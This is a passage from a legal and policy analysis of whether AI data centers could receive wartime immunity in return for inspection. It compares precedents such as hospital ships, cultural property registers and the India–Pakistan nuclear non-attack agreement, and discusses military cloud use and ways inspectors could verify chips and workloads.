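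In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted a resolution on digital threats in war. De Kerviler's *Protection of civilians against digital threats*, a teaching case published by the ICRC, reproduces parts of it. The conference called on warring parties to protect civilian critical infrastructure that serves several states, including the technical infrastructure the internet needs, such as undersea cables. Amazon's regional data centers in the Gulf could reasonably count as such infrastructure. The conference asked for protection "consistent with their international legal obligations", so the resolution's call adds no new duty. The resolution also lists installations containing dangerous forces separately from critical infrastructure, and a data center fits much more naturally under critical infrastructure.

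The computers that run a trained model provide the service to its customers, and they may be somewhere other than the site that trained it. A site that trains a model for customers in twenty countries therefore does not necessarily serve several states.

SMEX goes furthest, arguing that data centers should not be lawful targets, provided a clear firewall separates their military and civilian uses. It warns that without precautions they could become lawful targets. A training site with no military work would qualify, but ordinary law already protects it. SMEX's director, Mohamad Najem, compares the strategic importance of data centers to that of the electric grid. The comparison does not help his case, because armies often bomb electric grids.

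Inverarity, a researcher at the Open Data Institute writing for Chatham House, describes the data centers and seabed cables he wants to protect as "essential amenities". The training site probably would not fit that description, because the public can do without it for months.

### Protecting a site because inspectors need it

A different ground for protection would cover the training site, because bombing it could undermine inspections under an AI agreement. Inspectors would know that the site held 70,000 chips and could check what the chips were doing. If an enemy bombed the site, inspectors might be unable to tell which chips had burned and which the owner had removed in the confusion. An owner who saved 5,000 of them could secretly run a 7-megawatt cluster, with more than 300 times as many chips as Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. Other states would also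 see that a declared site had become a target, and might hide their own.

The law sometimes protects things because many states value them, not because they are dangerous. The 1954 Hague Convention protects cultural property such as monuments, museums and large libraries. Hutchins concludes that the internet fits this category badly because it is a means of reaching culture, not a specific object. A data center is a specific object, but nobody would call it cultural heritage. Other states would value it because they can inspect it.

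Protecting data centers because they are inspected has a weakness that Article 56 does not have. A broken reactor is dangerous whatever happens to the treaty, but an inspected data center is valuable only while inspections continue, and a war between the parties might end them. Inspections can continue during a war, as when IAEA inspectors visited Zaporizhzhia in September 2022 while Russian troops occupied it. An attack would also harm the agreement, even if the enemy argues that burned chips cannot train anything, because some chips might be missing and other states would now prefer to hide their sites.

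Iran made a similar appeal after the reported attack on Darkhoveyn, when it pointed out that the site was under IAEA safeguards. If Iran's account is right, the monitoring did not prevent the attack. But no treaty between Iran and the United States had promised immunity in return for that monitoring, whereas India and Pakistan have promised each other immunity for the nuclear installations on their lists.

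## Existing rules that grant immunity in return for openness

Article 56 protects a dam whether or not its owner has reported it to anyone. The rules on hospital ships, undefended towns, agreed zones and cultural sites come closer to the protected-status proposal, because they make immunity depend on giving notice, giving up military use or accepting outside checks. The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan is the nearest in subject, although it requires less openness than its yearly exchange of lists suggests. Discouragingly, several states have bombed nuclear sites that the owners had opened to international inspectors.

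### Hospital ships

Hospital ships have had immunity under treaties since 1899, and the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 sets the current terms. A state must give the other parties the ship's name and description, including its tonnage, length and number of masts and funnels, at least ten days before using it. The state must paint the ship white with red crosses, treat the wounded of every nationality and not use it for any military purpose. The enemy may then not attack or capture it.

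The enemy also checks the ship's compliance itself. Its warships may stop and search the ship, order it away, control its radio, put an officer on board and, in grave circumstances, detain it for up to seven days. The parties to the conflict may also put neutral observers on board. The ship may not possess or use a secret code, so the enemy can listen to everything it sends.

Navies have found the ban on hospital ships using codes awkward, because unencrypted messages can reveal where warships are. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, recommends letting hospital ships use encryption, provided they do not use it to send intelligence or gain any military advantage. AI companies would object to a similar ban much more strongly, because their customers expect encryption.

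A hospital ship loses its protection only if it commits acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian duties. Even then, the enemy must first warn the ship, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may act only if the ship ignores the warning.

States have broken the rule in major wars. In June 1918 a German submarine sank the *Llandovery Castle*, a Canadian hospital ship, killing 234 people. The attackers suspected the ship of carrying American airmen. A German court convicted two of the submarine's officers in 1921. In 1943 a Japanese submarine sank the Australian hospital ship *Centaur*, killing 268. But in the 1982 Falklands War, Britain and Argentina both ran hospital ships and agreed on a neutral area at sea for them, and neither attacked one.

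A navy gains little by sinking a hospital ship, and both sides usually have wounded sailors to protect. Hospital ships are also easy to search, because they sail where enemy warships can reach them. A data center sits deep in its owner's territory, so an enemy could not inspect it in wartime without help from the owner or from neutral inspectors.

### Undefended towns and demilitarized zones

Article 59 of the Protocol lets the authorities of a town near the front declare it a non-defended locality, which the enemy may not attack by any means. They must remove all combatants and mobile weapons, stop hostile use of fixed military installations, and end any activity in support of military operations. They send the enemy the declaration with the town's exact boundaries, and the enemy must honor it unless it replies at once that the town does not meet the conditions.

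A town declared a non-defended locality under Article 59 of Additional Protocol I must be open to occupation, so the enemy can easily enter and check that it is undefended. This condition makes Article 59 a poor model for data centers, because a government is unlikely to promise to hand over its largest AI site to save it from bombing.

The older practice of declaring "open cities" had a mixed record. The American command declared Manila an open city on December 26, 1941, and Japanese aircraft bombed its port area over the next two days. The Americans had no way to make Japan accept the declaration. The Protocol's rule may work better because it sets out conditions and requires the other side to reply.

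A demilitarized zone under Article 60 requires the enemy's agreement, and the party that holds the territory keeps control of it. That party must remove its troops and weapons and end "any activity linked to the military effort", a phrase whose meaning both sides must agree on. If the zone contained a data center, that meaning would determine whether contracts with a defense ministry, or taxes that fund the army, violated the agreement.

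The Bosnian town of Srebrenica shows how badly such a zone can fail. In May 1993 the commanders of the Bosnian government and Bosnian Serb armies signed an agreement that treated it as a demilitarized zone in the sense of Article 60. UN peacekeepers were to collect the defenders' weapons. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found in its 2001 judgment against General Radislav Krstić that both sides violated the agreement from the start. The defenders kept some weapons and raided Serb villages, while the Bosnian Serbs restricted supplies to the enclave. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured it and murdered 7,000 to 8,000 men and boys.

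Srebrenica had a written agreement, known boundaries and on-site monitors. But there were too few peacekeepers to disarm one side or stop the other, and nobody had decided what would happen if the defenders only partly complied. The murders were crimes regardless of the zone's status, but the partial disarmament gave the attackers a pretext for ignoring the zone.

### The cultural property registers

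The 1954 Hague Convention protects cultural property in general and gives more protection to a few sites that states enter in a register kept by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. A registered site must have no military use and must stand an adequate distance from large industrial centers and important military objectives such as airports and main railway lines. Other parties to the convention may object to an entry. In wartime, the state that registered the site must mark it and open it to international control.

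The owner gets a fairly weak promise in return. An enemy may withdraw the immunity in "exceptional cases of unavoidable military necessity", and the commander of a division can decide that such a case exists.

Few states applied, and in its first half-century the register listed only the Vatican City and a handful of shelters for artworks. The distance rule excluded most historic city centers because they tend to have railway stations. States also objected to entries for reasons that had little to do with the sites. When Cambodia tried to register the temples of Angkor in 1972, four states blocked the entry because they did not recognize its government. The system of international control has operated only once, after the 1967 Arab–Israeli war.

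The Convention's Second Protocol, adopted in 1999, drops the distance rule and instead requires the state to declare that it will not use the site for military purposes or to shield military sites. A committee of 12 states then decides whether to list the site, which must also be of the greatest importance for humanity and protected by domestic law.

A listed site keeps its immunity unless the committee removes that immunity or the site's use makes it a military objective, for example when soldiers move into a museum. An enemy may attack a site being used this way only if no other feasible method would end the use. Except in immediate self-defense, the highest operational level of command must give the order, and the enemy must first give a warning and allow reasonable time for the use to end.

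The Second Protocol's system is probably the best legal template for a protected data center, since it combines a list, a pledge and graduated loss of protection. Its committee gave provisional protection to 20 Ukrainian sites in September 2023 and to 34 Lebanese sites in November 2024. These entries were meant to deter attacks by Russia and Israel, but the system has hardly had a fair test because neither state has joined the Protocol, although both are parties to the 1954 Convention. The United States and China have not joined the Protocol either.

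### The India–Pakistan agreement

Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 made Pakistan fear that India, perhaps with Israeli help, might bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reports that Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would answer with strikes on nuclear facilities in Mumbai. On December 17, 1985, the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and the Pakistani president, Zia-ul-Haq, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Their diplomats turned the promise into a treaty over three rounds of talks.

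The agreement has three articles, the last of which deals with ratification. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) reproduces the full text. Under Article I, each party must refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation or facility in the other country, and from encouraging such action. Under Article II, each party must tell the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every January 1 and whenever there is a change. The treaty entered into force on January 27, 1991, and the two states first exchanged lists on January 1, 1992.

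The definition covers power and research reactors, fuel fabrication, enrichment, isotope separation, reprocessing, and any other place with nuclear fuel or significant quantities of radioactive material. That goes well beyond the power reactors in Article 56. The ban applies whether or not an attack would release radiation or kill civilians, and it has no exception for military use.

ThePrint's *What's the India-Pakistan civil nuclear facilities 'non-attack' pact* (2025) describes the agreement as covering civilian facilities, but the text contains no such limit. The agreement covers enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can make the explosive material for nuclear weapons. On the plain wording, each country has promised not to attack plants that supply warheads aimed at it.

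### How much the lists reveal

In return for this very broad immunity, neither state has to disclose much. India made sure that the agreement provided for no inspections. During the talks, Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to help carry out the agreement. India suspected that Pakistan would use the clause to introduce mutual inspections, which Pakistan had long proposed, and Pakistan dropped it.

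The lists are secret, except for those of 1999, which give coordinates in degrees and minutes but not seconds. Mehmood estimates that this places a site within a circle with a radius of 3 to 6 kilometers. A circle with a 6-kilometer radius covers 113 square kilometers. For some sensitive sites, the coordinates are those of a nearby town.

These coordinates are too vague for an air force to bomb a building from them alone, which answers a common objection that such lists give a surprise attacker a set of targets. An AI agreement could not use such vague coordinates, because inspectors who have to count chips need to know which building to enter.

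The lists are probably incomplete as well. Toby Dalton, a nuclear policy expert writing for the Stimson Center, reports that Indian and Pakistani analysts consistently regard them as partial, and that some think each side has left out one enrichment plant. He considers it almost certain that neither side lists its nuclear weapon storage sites. He adds that the agreement should in theory favor the more transparent state, since its declared sites would be safe, but that neither state is willing to risk declaring sites that matter militarily.

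Mehmood does not regard an incomplete list as a violation. He reads Article II as letting each party choose which sites to list, because it does not say that the list must include all of them. That reading seems generous. Article II refers to a party's "nuclear installations and facilities" without suggesting that the party may choose among them, and a state that may omit any site it likes has promised to declare almost nothing. But neither government has ever publicly accused the other of violating Article II, so both may prefer the looser reading.

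It is also unclear whether a site must be on the list to be immune. Article I protects "any" nuclear installation and does not mention the list, which suggests that even a secret plant is protected. Mehmood lists the status of unlisted sites as one of the questions the two states have yet to settle. If secret sites have the same immunity, the agreement does not reward openness, unlike the rule on hospital ships, which protects a ship only if the enemy has been told about it.

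Unfinished plants are another gap in the agreement. Dalton thinks India need not list a plant until it holds nuclear material. The attack that led to the agreement hit Osirak, a reactor that was still unfinished.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, notes in its treaty summary *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* that the agreement has an unclear definition and no compliance measures. The agreement also has no body to hear complaints and no rule on how a site might lose its protection. In 1999 the two governments agreed in principle to consult regularly about their arms control agreements, but they never set up a forum for this. Mehmood recommends creating one and reaching an understanding that the ban extends to cyberattacks. The phrase "any action" in Article I arguably covers cyberattacks already, at least if they cause damage.

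### Why Pakistan would not extend it

India has twice proposed widening the agreement to cover population centers and economic targets. After the first proposal, in January 1994, Pakistan worried that the change would appear to legalize nuclear weapons in South Asia. It asked India to show good faith by withdrawing troop concentrations, long-range artillery, missiles and deep-penetration aircraft from positions that threatened Pakistani cities. India did not take up the suggestion. India repeated the proposal in October 1998, after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan refused again.

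Mehmood attributes Pakistan's refusal to the military balance. India's economy is about ten times the size of Pakistan's, and most of Pakistan's big cities and industries lie close to the border. To deter an invasion by a stronger army, Pakistan relies on the threat to destroy things that India values. Promising to spare India's economic centers would have weakened that threat without reducing India's conventional advantage.

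Data centers are economic targets too, and a weaker state could reason about them as Pakistan did. If it could not match a rival's AI industry, the ability to destroy that industry might be one of its few means of pressure.

Unequal numbers of sites cause a related difficulty. India has 5,102 large dams and Pakistan has 163, so Dalton, who would extend the agreement to them, suggests that each state declare an equal number, such as its 50 or 75 most dangerous. Akhtar and Neog are wary of such additions because they think the agreement has lasted by being narrow and simple. They may be right about why it has lasted, but a two-page pact without verification would be of little use as a model for an AI agreement whose purpose is verification.

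### May 2025

The agreement's most severe recent test began on April 22, 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty. Pakistan claimed a right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India. The two countries fought with missiles, drones and artillery from May 7 to 10. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls the conflict their most serious military crisis in decades. India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time.

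Reports soon spread that India had hit Kirana Hills, an area near the Pakistani city of Sargodha associated with Pakistan's nuclear program. An Indian air marshal denied it and said India had not known of any nuclear installation there. The IAEA found no release of radiation from any Pakistani nuclear facility, according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025).

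In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, who had been India's chief of defense staff during the fighting, gave a different account. He said India had sent many loitering munitions, drones that circle looking for a target and then dive onto it, to find radars around Sargodha. They could fly for about two hours, and one that found nothing "must have come and hit one of those hills". He maintained that India had not aimed at the site. The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026) reports that Pakistan rejected his account and denied that any strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure had been compromised.

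The Tribune's *Former CDS’s Kirana Hills remarks raise questions on India’s Operation Sindoor* (2026) points out that the IAEA's finding fits his version, because a small weapon can hit a hill without releasing radioactive material. His remarks, which the article treats as a reversal of India's earlier position, are not an admission that India broke the agreement. Article I bans only action "aimed at" causing damage, so a stray munition would not violate it even if Kirana Hills were on Pakistan's list. As a weapons store, the site may well not be listed. A promise to spare data centers would have the same weakness in drone warfare unless it also required attackers to take care near listed sites.

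Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* cites a New York Times report that an alleged Indian strike on the Nur Khan air base particularly worried American officials because the base is near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces. The agreement protects installations with nuclear material, so it presumably does not cover a headquarters.

The two governments exchanged lists again on January 1, 2026, although their relations were still in a deep freeze.

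### Did the agreement restrain them?

Supporters give the agreement much of the credit for the absence of attacks on nuclear sites. NTI's *What can we learn from South Asia's most under-appreciated nuclear safeguard?* (2025), written just after the ceasefire, claims that the 1988 pact, not missile defense, kept these sites from being attacked in May. Mehmood finds no verified case since 1988 of either side attacking or planning to attack the other's nuclear sites, despite the Kargil war of 1999, the air clashes of 2019 and many skirmishes. He argues that commanders now need political leaders' permission to strike such a site, which slows decisions in a crisis. He also believes that both armed forces spend less on defending nuclear sites than they otherwise would.

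Lower spending on air defense would be good evidence that states rely on the promise. But Mehmood describes it only as an apparent effect and cites no budgets or deployments. He also presumes that both forces have programmed their weapons to avoid the listed coordinates, though he acknowledges that nobody can verify war plans from public sources.

Pakistan's conduct in 1998 suggests much less trust. Early on May 28, hours before its nuclear tests, it summoned the Indian envoy and warned of the consequences of any attack on its nuclear sites, because it had intelligence reports of a joint Indian and Israeli strike. India replied that it stood by the agreement, Israel denied any such plan, and the US government concluded that an attack was unlikely. The agreement gave India a way to reassure Pakistan, but it had not kept Pakistan from expecting an attack.

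Sceptics reply that neither state had good reason to strike. Bombing a reactor or an enrichment plant could spread contamination near the attacker's own border, and the other side could retaliate in kind or, since 1998, with nuclear weapons. NTI's article itself attributes the agreement's survival to mutual fear of fallout, which makes it hard to say what the written agreement adds. Both sides also held back in other ways in May 2025. India's first strikes avoided Pakistani military targets, and no piloted aircraft appears to have crossed into the other side's airspace.

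The sceptics have the stronger case on deliberate attacks. A real test of the agreement would be a war in which one side had much to gain by destroying a covered site. Weapons stores come closest to being such a site, and Dalton expects both sides to attack them in an escalating conflict regardless of the agreement.

The pact probably did more to calm fears in peacetime. Surprise attack was a real worry in the mid-1980s, and the leaders' public promise seems to have eased it even before there was a treaty. The exchange of lists has also survived crises that ended or suspended other agreements, though it requires so little of the parties that they have hardly any reason to stop.

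The risks of fallout and a nuclear response best explain the restraint. A burning data center spreads no fallout, and attacking one would not usually provoke a nuclear response. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned in NDTV's *Explained* that such arrangements cannot be transferred automatically even to nuclear sites in other regions.

### Attacks on inspected nuclear sites

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires much more openness than the India–Pakistan agreement does. A member without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and admit inspectors, under a system known as safeguards, but it does not receive immunity from attack in return.

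Iraq was a member when eight Israeli F-16s bombed its Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981. France had supplied the reactor, which had not yet started up. Israel argued that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, and that bombing it once it was running would have risked exposing Baghdad to fallout. Israel did not trust the inspectors to catch Iraq in time.

Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. The resolution recognized Iraq's right to compensation and noted that the IAEA had found safeguards in Iraq satisfactory up to then. It imposed no sanctions, and Israel paid no compensation.

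Mehmood cites research suggesting that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor may have sped up Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons. After the raid, Iraq worked on enriching uranium in secret, and inspectors learned the extent of the program only after the 1991 Gulf War. This is the strongest historical support for the worry behind the protected-status proposal, that bombing inspected sites drives the work to places inspectors cannot see. The evidence is not conclusive, because Iraq may have wanted weapons before the raid and might have built secret plants anyway.

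Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s, and American aircraft destroyed Iraq's research reactors in 1991. The Stuxnet computer virus hit Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which inspectors visited regularly, and in 2021 the plant had an explosion and blackout that Iran blamed on Israel. By contrast, the reactor that Israel bombed in Syria in 2007 had never been declared.

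On June 13, 2025, Israel began a campaign against Iran that included strikes on Natanz, and on June 22 the United States bombed Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. Iran had declared all three sites to the IAEA. It had built Fordow inside a mountain and kept it secret until 2009, but the United States still struck it with bunker-buster bombs.

The day before the Israeli attack, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, largely over past activities at undeclared places. The attackers could therefore argue that inspection had already failed, but inspectors had been able to measure the declared uranium until the attacks. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and inspectors could then no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

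Chips missing from a bombed data center would be even harder to trace, because they give off no radiation to help a search.

### Attempts to ban such attacks

The attack on Osirak also led to an effort to ban military attacks on nuclear facilities by treaty. In the early 1980s the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, compiled draft provisions, including a version for facilities under IAEA safeguards. Sweden wanted to attach the ban to a proposed treaty on radiological weapons. The talks produced no treaty.

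The IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states vote, also took up the subject. In a 1987 resolution it noted the "urgency of concluding an international agreement" and asked the director general to build on the work in Geneva. In September 1990 it adopted another resolution against armed attacks on peaceful nuclear installations. Such resolutions do not bind states, and the United States bombed Iraq's reactors four months later.

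In September 2025 Iran proposed a new resolution against attacks on nuclear sites, with support from China and Russia, but withdrew it before a vote after heavy American lobbying. States that bomb nuclear sites to stop a weapons program do not want a rule against doing so, and the United States had also long resisted the narrower ban in Article 56.

African states succeeded on a smaller scale with the Treaty of Pelindaba, which was adopted in 1996, has been in force since 2009 and makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Its parties must accept IAEA safeguards and may not carry out, assist or encourage armed attacks on nuclear installations in the zone. Akhtar and Neog point out that the ban is unqualified and defines installations broadly, as in the India–Pakistan agreement. On paper, the treaty fully exchanges inspection for immunity, but the ban binds only the African parties, which have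 few installations and little reason to bomb them. The treaty's protocols for outside powers concern nuclear weapons and do not repeat the ban on attacking installations.

### What the models imply for the argument

| Model | What the owner declares, and to whom | Use given up | Who may check | How protection ends | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ships | Name and description, to the enemy | All military use, secret codes | The enemy, neutral observers | Harmful acts, after an ignored warning | Sinkings in both world wars; respected in 1982 |
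| Non-defended localities | Exact boundaries, to the enemy | Defense and all support for operations | The enemy, which may walk in | The town stops meeting the conditions | Earlier "open cities" had mixed results |
| Demilitarized zones | Boundaries, in an agreement | Activity linked to the military effort | Supervisors named in the agreement | Material breach | Collapse at Srebrenica |
| 1954 cultural register | The site, to UNESCO | Military use | International control in wartime | Enemy violation or "unavoidable military necessity" | Almost unused |
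| 1999 cultural list | The site and a pledge, to a 12-state committee | Military use, shielding | The committee | Committee decision, or use as a military objective | Russia and Israel not bound |
| India–Pakistan agreement | Approximate coordinates, to each other | None | Nobody | No provision | No confirmed deliberate attack |
| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material and facilities, to the IAEA | Nuclear weapons work | IAEA inspectors | No immunity to lose | Attacks on Iraq and Iran |

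The India–Pakistan agreement supports the second premise, that the law can shield a military objective, more strongly than Article 56 does. India and Pakistan are enemies and neither is party to the Protocol, yet they gave complete immunity to plants that serve their weapons programs. The law of armed conflict would not stop the United States and China from making a similar promise about data centers.

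The older models give less support because they require owners to keep the protected object out of the war altogether. The 1999 cultural list still limits attacks on a site that soldiers have started to use, but only so that the owner can end the misuse. None of these models is a precedent for protecting a data center with permanent military tenants. The only close parallel would be an Indian or Pakistani enrichment plant, whose owner does not have to show it to anyone.

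The fifth premise is that states would stop attacking and threatening such sites, but their record is poor where they feared what a site would produce. Israel bombed Osirak in 1981 because it expected Iraq to use the reactor to build a bomb, and the 2025 attacks on Iran had a similar purpose. Neither Israel nor the United States had promised Iraq or Iran immunity, so these cases do not show that such a promise would have failed, but they do show that inspection alone did not reassure the attackers. A state that believed its rival was close to a decisive AI system would have the same motive, and might also feel, as Israel did, that it had to strike before the work was finished.

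## Keeping military work out of a protected site, and showing it

Most of the older bargains that exchange immunity for openness require the owner to keep the protected object out of the war. The fourth premise of the case for protected data centers is that a state can do the same, or at least keep military use low, and prove it. Armed forces already rent much commercial computing, so a state would have to move some existing military work out of protected sites as well as keep new work from coming in.

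### What armed forces run on commercial clouds

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a Pentagon contract called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). Copp and O'Brien (2022) put its value at $9 billion and reported that it would cover unclassified, secret and top-secret data. MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace* reports that it had generated more than $3.9 billion in orders by June 2026, and that draft documents for its successor included a request for AI at every level of classification. In September the Pentagon opened bidding on that successor, which could be worth $21.6 billion over ten years. MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract* reports that officials want cloud services closer to military operations, including those of commands outside the continental United States.

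Single orders can be large. OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) describes one under which Amazon provides two and a half years of off-premise computing for missile defense. DVIDS, the military's media service, reports that the US Navy has placed orders with all four companies. The notices identify the customer but not the building, which an attacker or an inspector would need to know.

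Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands and ran an OpenAI language model on Microsoft's cloud. Just Security reports that Microsoft cut off the unit's access in October 2025. If the Netherlands had declared those data centers free of military work, it would have been vouching for a foreign army's conduct, which it may have known nothing about.

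Microsoft's decision shows that a provider can evict a military customer. But company policy is a poor basis for a treaty promise, because companies change it. Buzatu notes that OpenAI deleted its explicit ban on military uses in January 2024, that Meta opened its models to defense agencies later that year, and that Google dropped its pledge against AI for weapons in February 2025.

NATO divides its work by level of secrecy. In November 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract worth several million dollars to supply an "air-gapped" cloud for a NATO analysis and training center. An air-gapped system has no connection to the global internet (Breaking Defense, 2025). Ten weeks earlier, Britain's defense ministry had given Google a contract for secret, air-gapped work, according to The Stack.

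Less sensitive NATO work can go to ordinary commercial sites. ITPro's *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval* reports that Amazon is now approved to handle information marked "NATO Restricted" in any of its 15 cloud regions (groups of data centers) in member states. Computertrends' Czech report *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování* cites the head of NATO's communications agency as saying that about 80 percent of administrative and operational work takes place at that level. Current policy keeps secret work out of commercial clouds. Any building in those 15 regions might carry alliance work, and an outsider cannot tell which ones do.

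Much of the commercial computing that armies use is presumably storage, communications and office software, none of which needs the largest AI sites. NATO also processes intelligence and logistics data with small models on its own machines. An army could therefore probably give up the largest AI data centers without giving up commercial computing. That may change if armies come to depend on the biggest models, which need far more chips to run.

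### Why computing is harder to classify than a dam

Article 56 treats military use of a dam as unusual, but renting computers to an army is normal business for a data center. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), computing power is much more dual-use than fissile material or even DNA synthesis tools.

An army with spare chips elsewhere can also move its computing work quickly. A model stored in a one-terabyte file crosses a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in about 80 seconds, and the army can be running it at the new site a few minutes later. A large archive, such as a thousand terabytes of satellite images, would take most of a day over the same connection.

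Buzatu explains that cloud companies route work between sites according to demand and speed, and that they hide this routing from outsiders for security and commercial reasons.

The hardest case is a general-purpose model. Suppose the site trains one with only civilian customers in mind, and six months later the army licenses a copy and uses it on its own servers to plan strikes. Under Just Security's reading, the finished training does not make the site a target. But the owner is now training the next version, and everyone expects the army to license that too.

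Negotiators could define military work to include training any model that an army will later use. That would disqualify nearly every leading AI developer, and nobody could verify it, because the army would use the model later and somewhere else. A narrower definition would count only work that the site does for armed forces. Inspectors might be able to check that, but an enemy would have to spare a data center even if it expected to face the center's next model in battle.

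### The army's 4 megawatts under three rules

In the 100-megawatt example, the army rents 4 megawatts, or nearly 3,000 chips, to analyze drone and satellite images. If the rule allowed no military work, the army would have to leave. Image analysis is easy to classify as military work. Running an army's payroll or summarizing a manual for a lieutenant on a commercial chatbot is harder to classify, because the users are military but the tasks are ordinary. Hickey and colleagues warn that when a government buys ordinary commercial products, a company may be able to separate that use only at the level of the end user. A site that runs a public chatbot could hardly promise that no soldier uses it, but a site that only trains models could.

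A rule that ended the site's immunity over a single military job would also give an enemy a strong reason to look for one, or even to plant one by renting a few servers under a false name.

A threshold copied from Article 56 would let the army stay unless it received regular, significant and direct support from the site. Daily image analysis is regular support, and it is direct if the results go to units in combat. Whether it is significant depends on what other capacity the army has for this work. If these chips do most of its image analysis, the site fails the test. But if the army spreads the same work over ten protected sites, it has fewer than 300 chips in each and can claim that no single site's support is significant. An army would then gain by scattering its work among protected civilian sites, which is close to using them as shields.

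Article 56 also requires that an attack be the only feasible way to end the support. It is unclear how this applies to computing, because the army's programs could restart at another site an hour after the enemy destroys the building. If "support" means the help that this building gave, the attack ended it. If it means the computing that the army receives, the attack didn't end it and so can't have been the only way to do so. The first reading fits the text better, since Article 56 concerns the support a particular installation provides. Even under that reading, the enemy would have to rule out cutting the data cables, disabling the army's servers with a cyber operation, and demanding that the owner evict the army.

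An enemy could still meet the condition in some cases. Bombing might be the only option left if the army's data were already inside, the army had no other chips to move to, the enemy couldn't cut its satellite links, and the owner ignored a demand to evict it. A military training run might also meet the condition, because it needs little outside contact until it finishes, so cutting the cables would not stop it. In most other cases, either the work can move, and bombing achieves little, or a less destructive method would do. A data center with a military tenant would therefore be immune nearly all the time. The United States rejected Article 56 because it wanted to remain free to attack power stations, so it would probably reject this too.

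A separate-sites rule would apply to hardware instead of individual computing jobs. Computers that the army owns or rents for its own use would have to be in separate buildings, away from the protected site. The rule would not cover a soldier's use of a public chatbot. The army's 4 megawatts would move to a small data center protected only by ordinary law.

NATO's Google contract shows that armed forces will accept air-gapped systems for sensitive work. Cutting network connections is not enough, however, because military servers in a commercial hall would still make the whole hall a military objective under the prevailing view. The rule would therefore have to require separate buildings and preferably separate power.

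Separation would make the army less flexible, and in a long war a government would be tempted to take over the other 96 megawatts. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the army would also have to declare its new site, which would hold nearly 180 times as many chips as anyone may keep outside declared facilities. The site would be a lawful target and declaring it would bring no immunity, so the army might well try to hide it.

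Even so, requiring separate sites looks like the most workable of the three rules, because inspectors could check much of it by finding out whose machines are in the building.

### What inspectors could check

Researchers designed most of the proposed checks to find forbidden AI training, not to find out whether the customer is an army. A strict AI agreement could make military customers harder to detect. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit they estimate 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach. At the same rate, 70,000 chips would reach it in about four hours, so large sites would spend most of their time running existing models for customers, which is the work where military use is easiest to hide. An agreement with a much higher limit would leave more sites that only train models.

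*Chip inventories.* The draft would give states 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, with the type, number and serial numbers of its chips where available, and would then require updates at least every 90 days. Owners would have to announce transfers 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, which would help inspectors account for chips after a bombing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access to the buildings. An inventory would reveal that chips had been moved to a secret army site, but it would not detect an army renting chips that stay in their racks.

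*Power draw.* Training and running a model can produce different patterns of electricity use. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work this way if a state is trying to deceive inspectors, but easier if the inspectors had temporary access to the code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the idea to the current drawn by individual chips. It uses data from Nvidia H200 chips doing training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work. The data include training episodes hidden inside declared customer service, which is a realistic way to cheat on a training limit. But even a perfect classifier would not reveal military work, because analyzing satellite images of trenches could draw the same current as analyzing satellite images of wheat fields.

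Limits on the speed of connections between chips have the same gap, because they would not stop military inference on text. Scher and Thiergart consider these limits especially promising because slow outside connections would cripple a large training run but still allow text inference.

*Inspections.* *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as something states could use now, though it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audit it discusses, which combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. An inspector can find a locked room full of army equipment, but software is harder to catch. The draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach a site within 12 hours from an international airport, and the army could move a program in minutes.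 Permanent staff would shorten that delay. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

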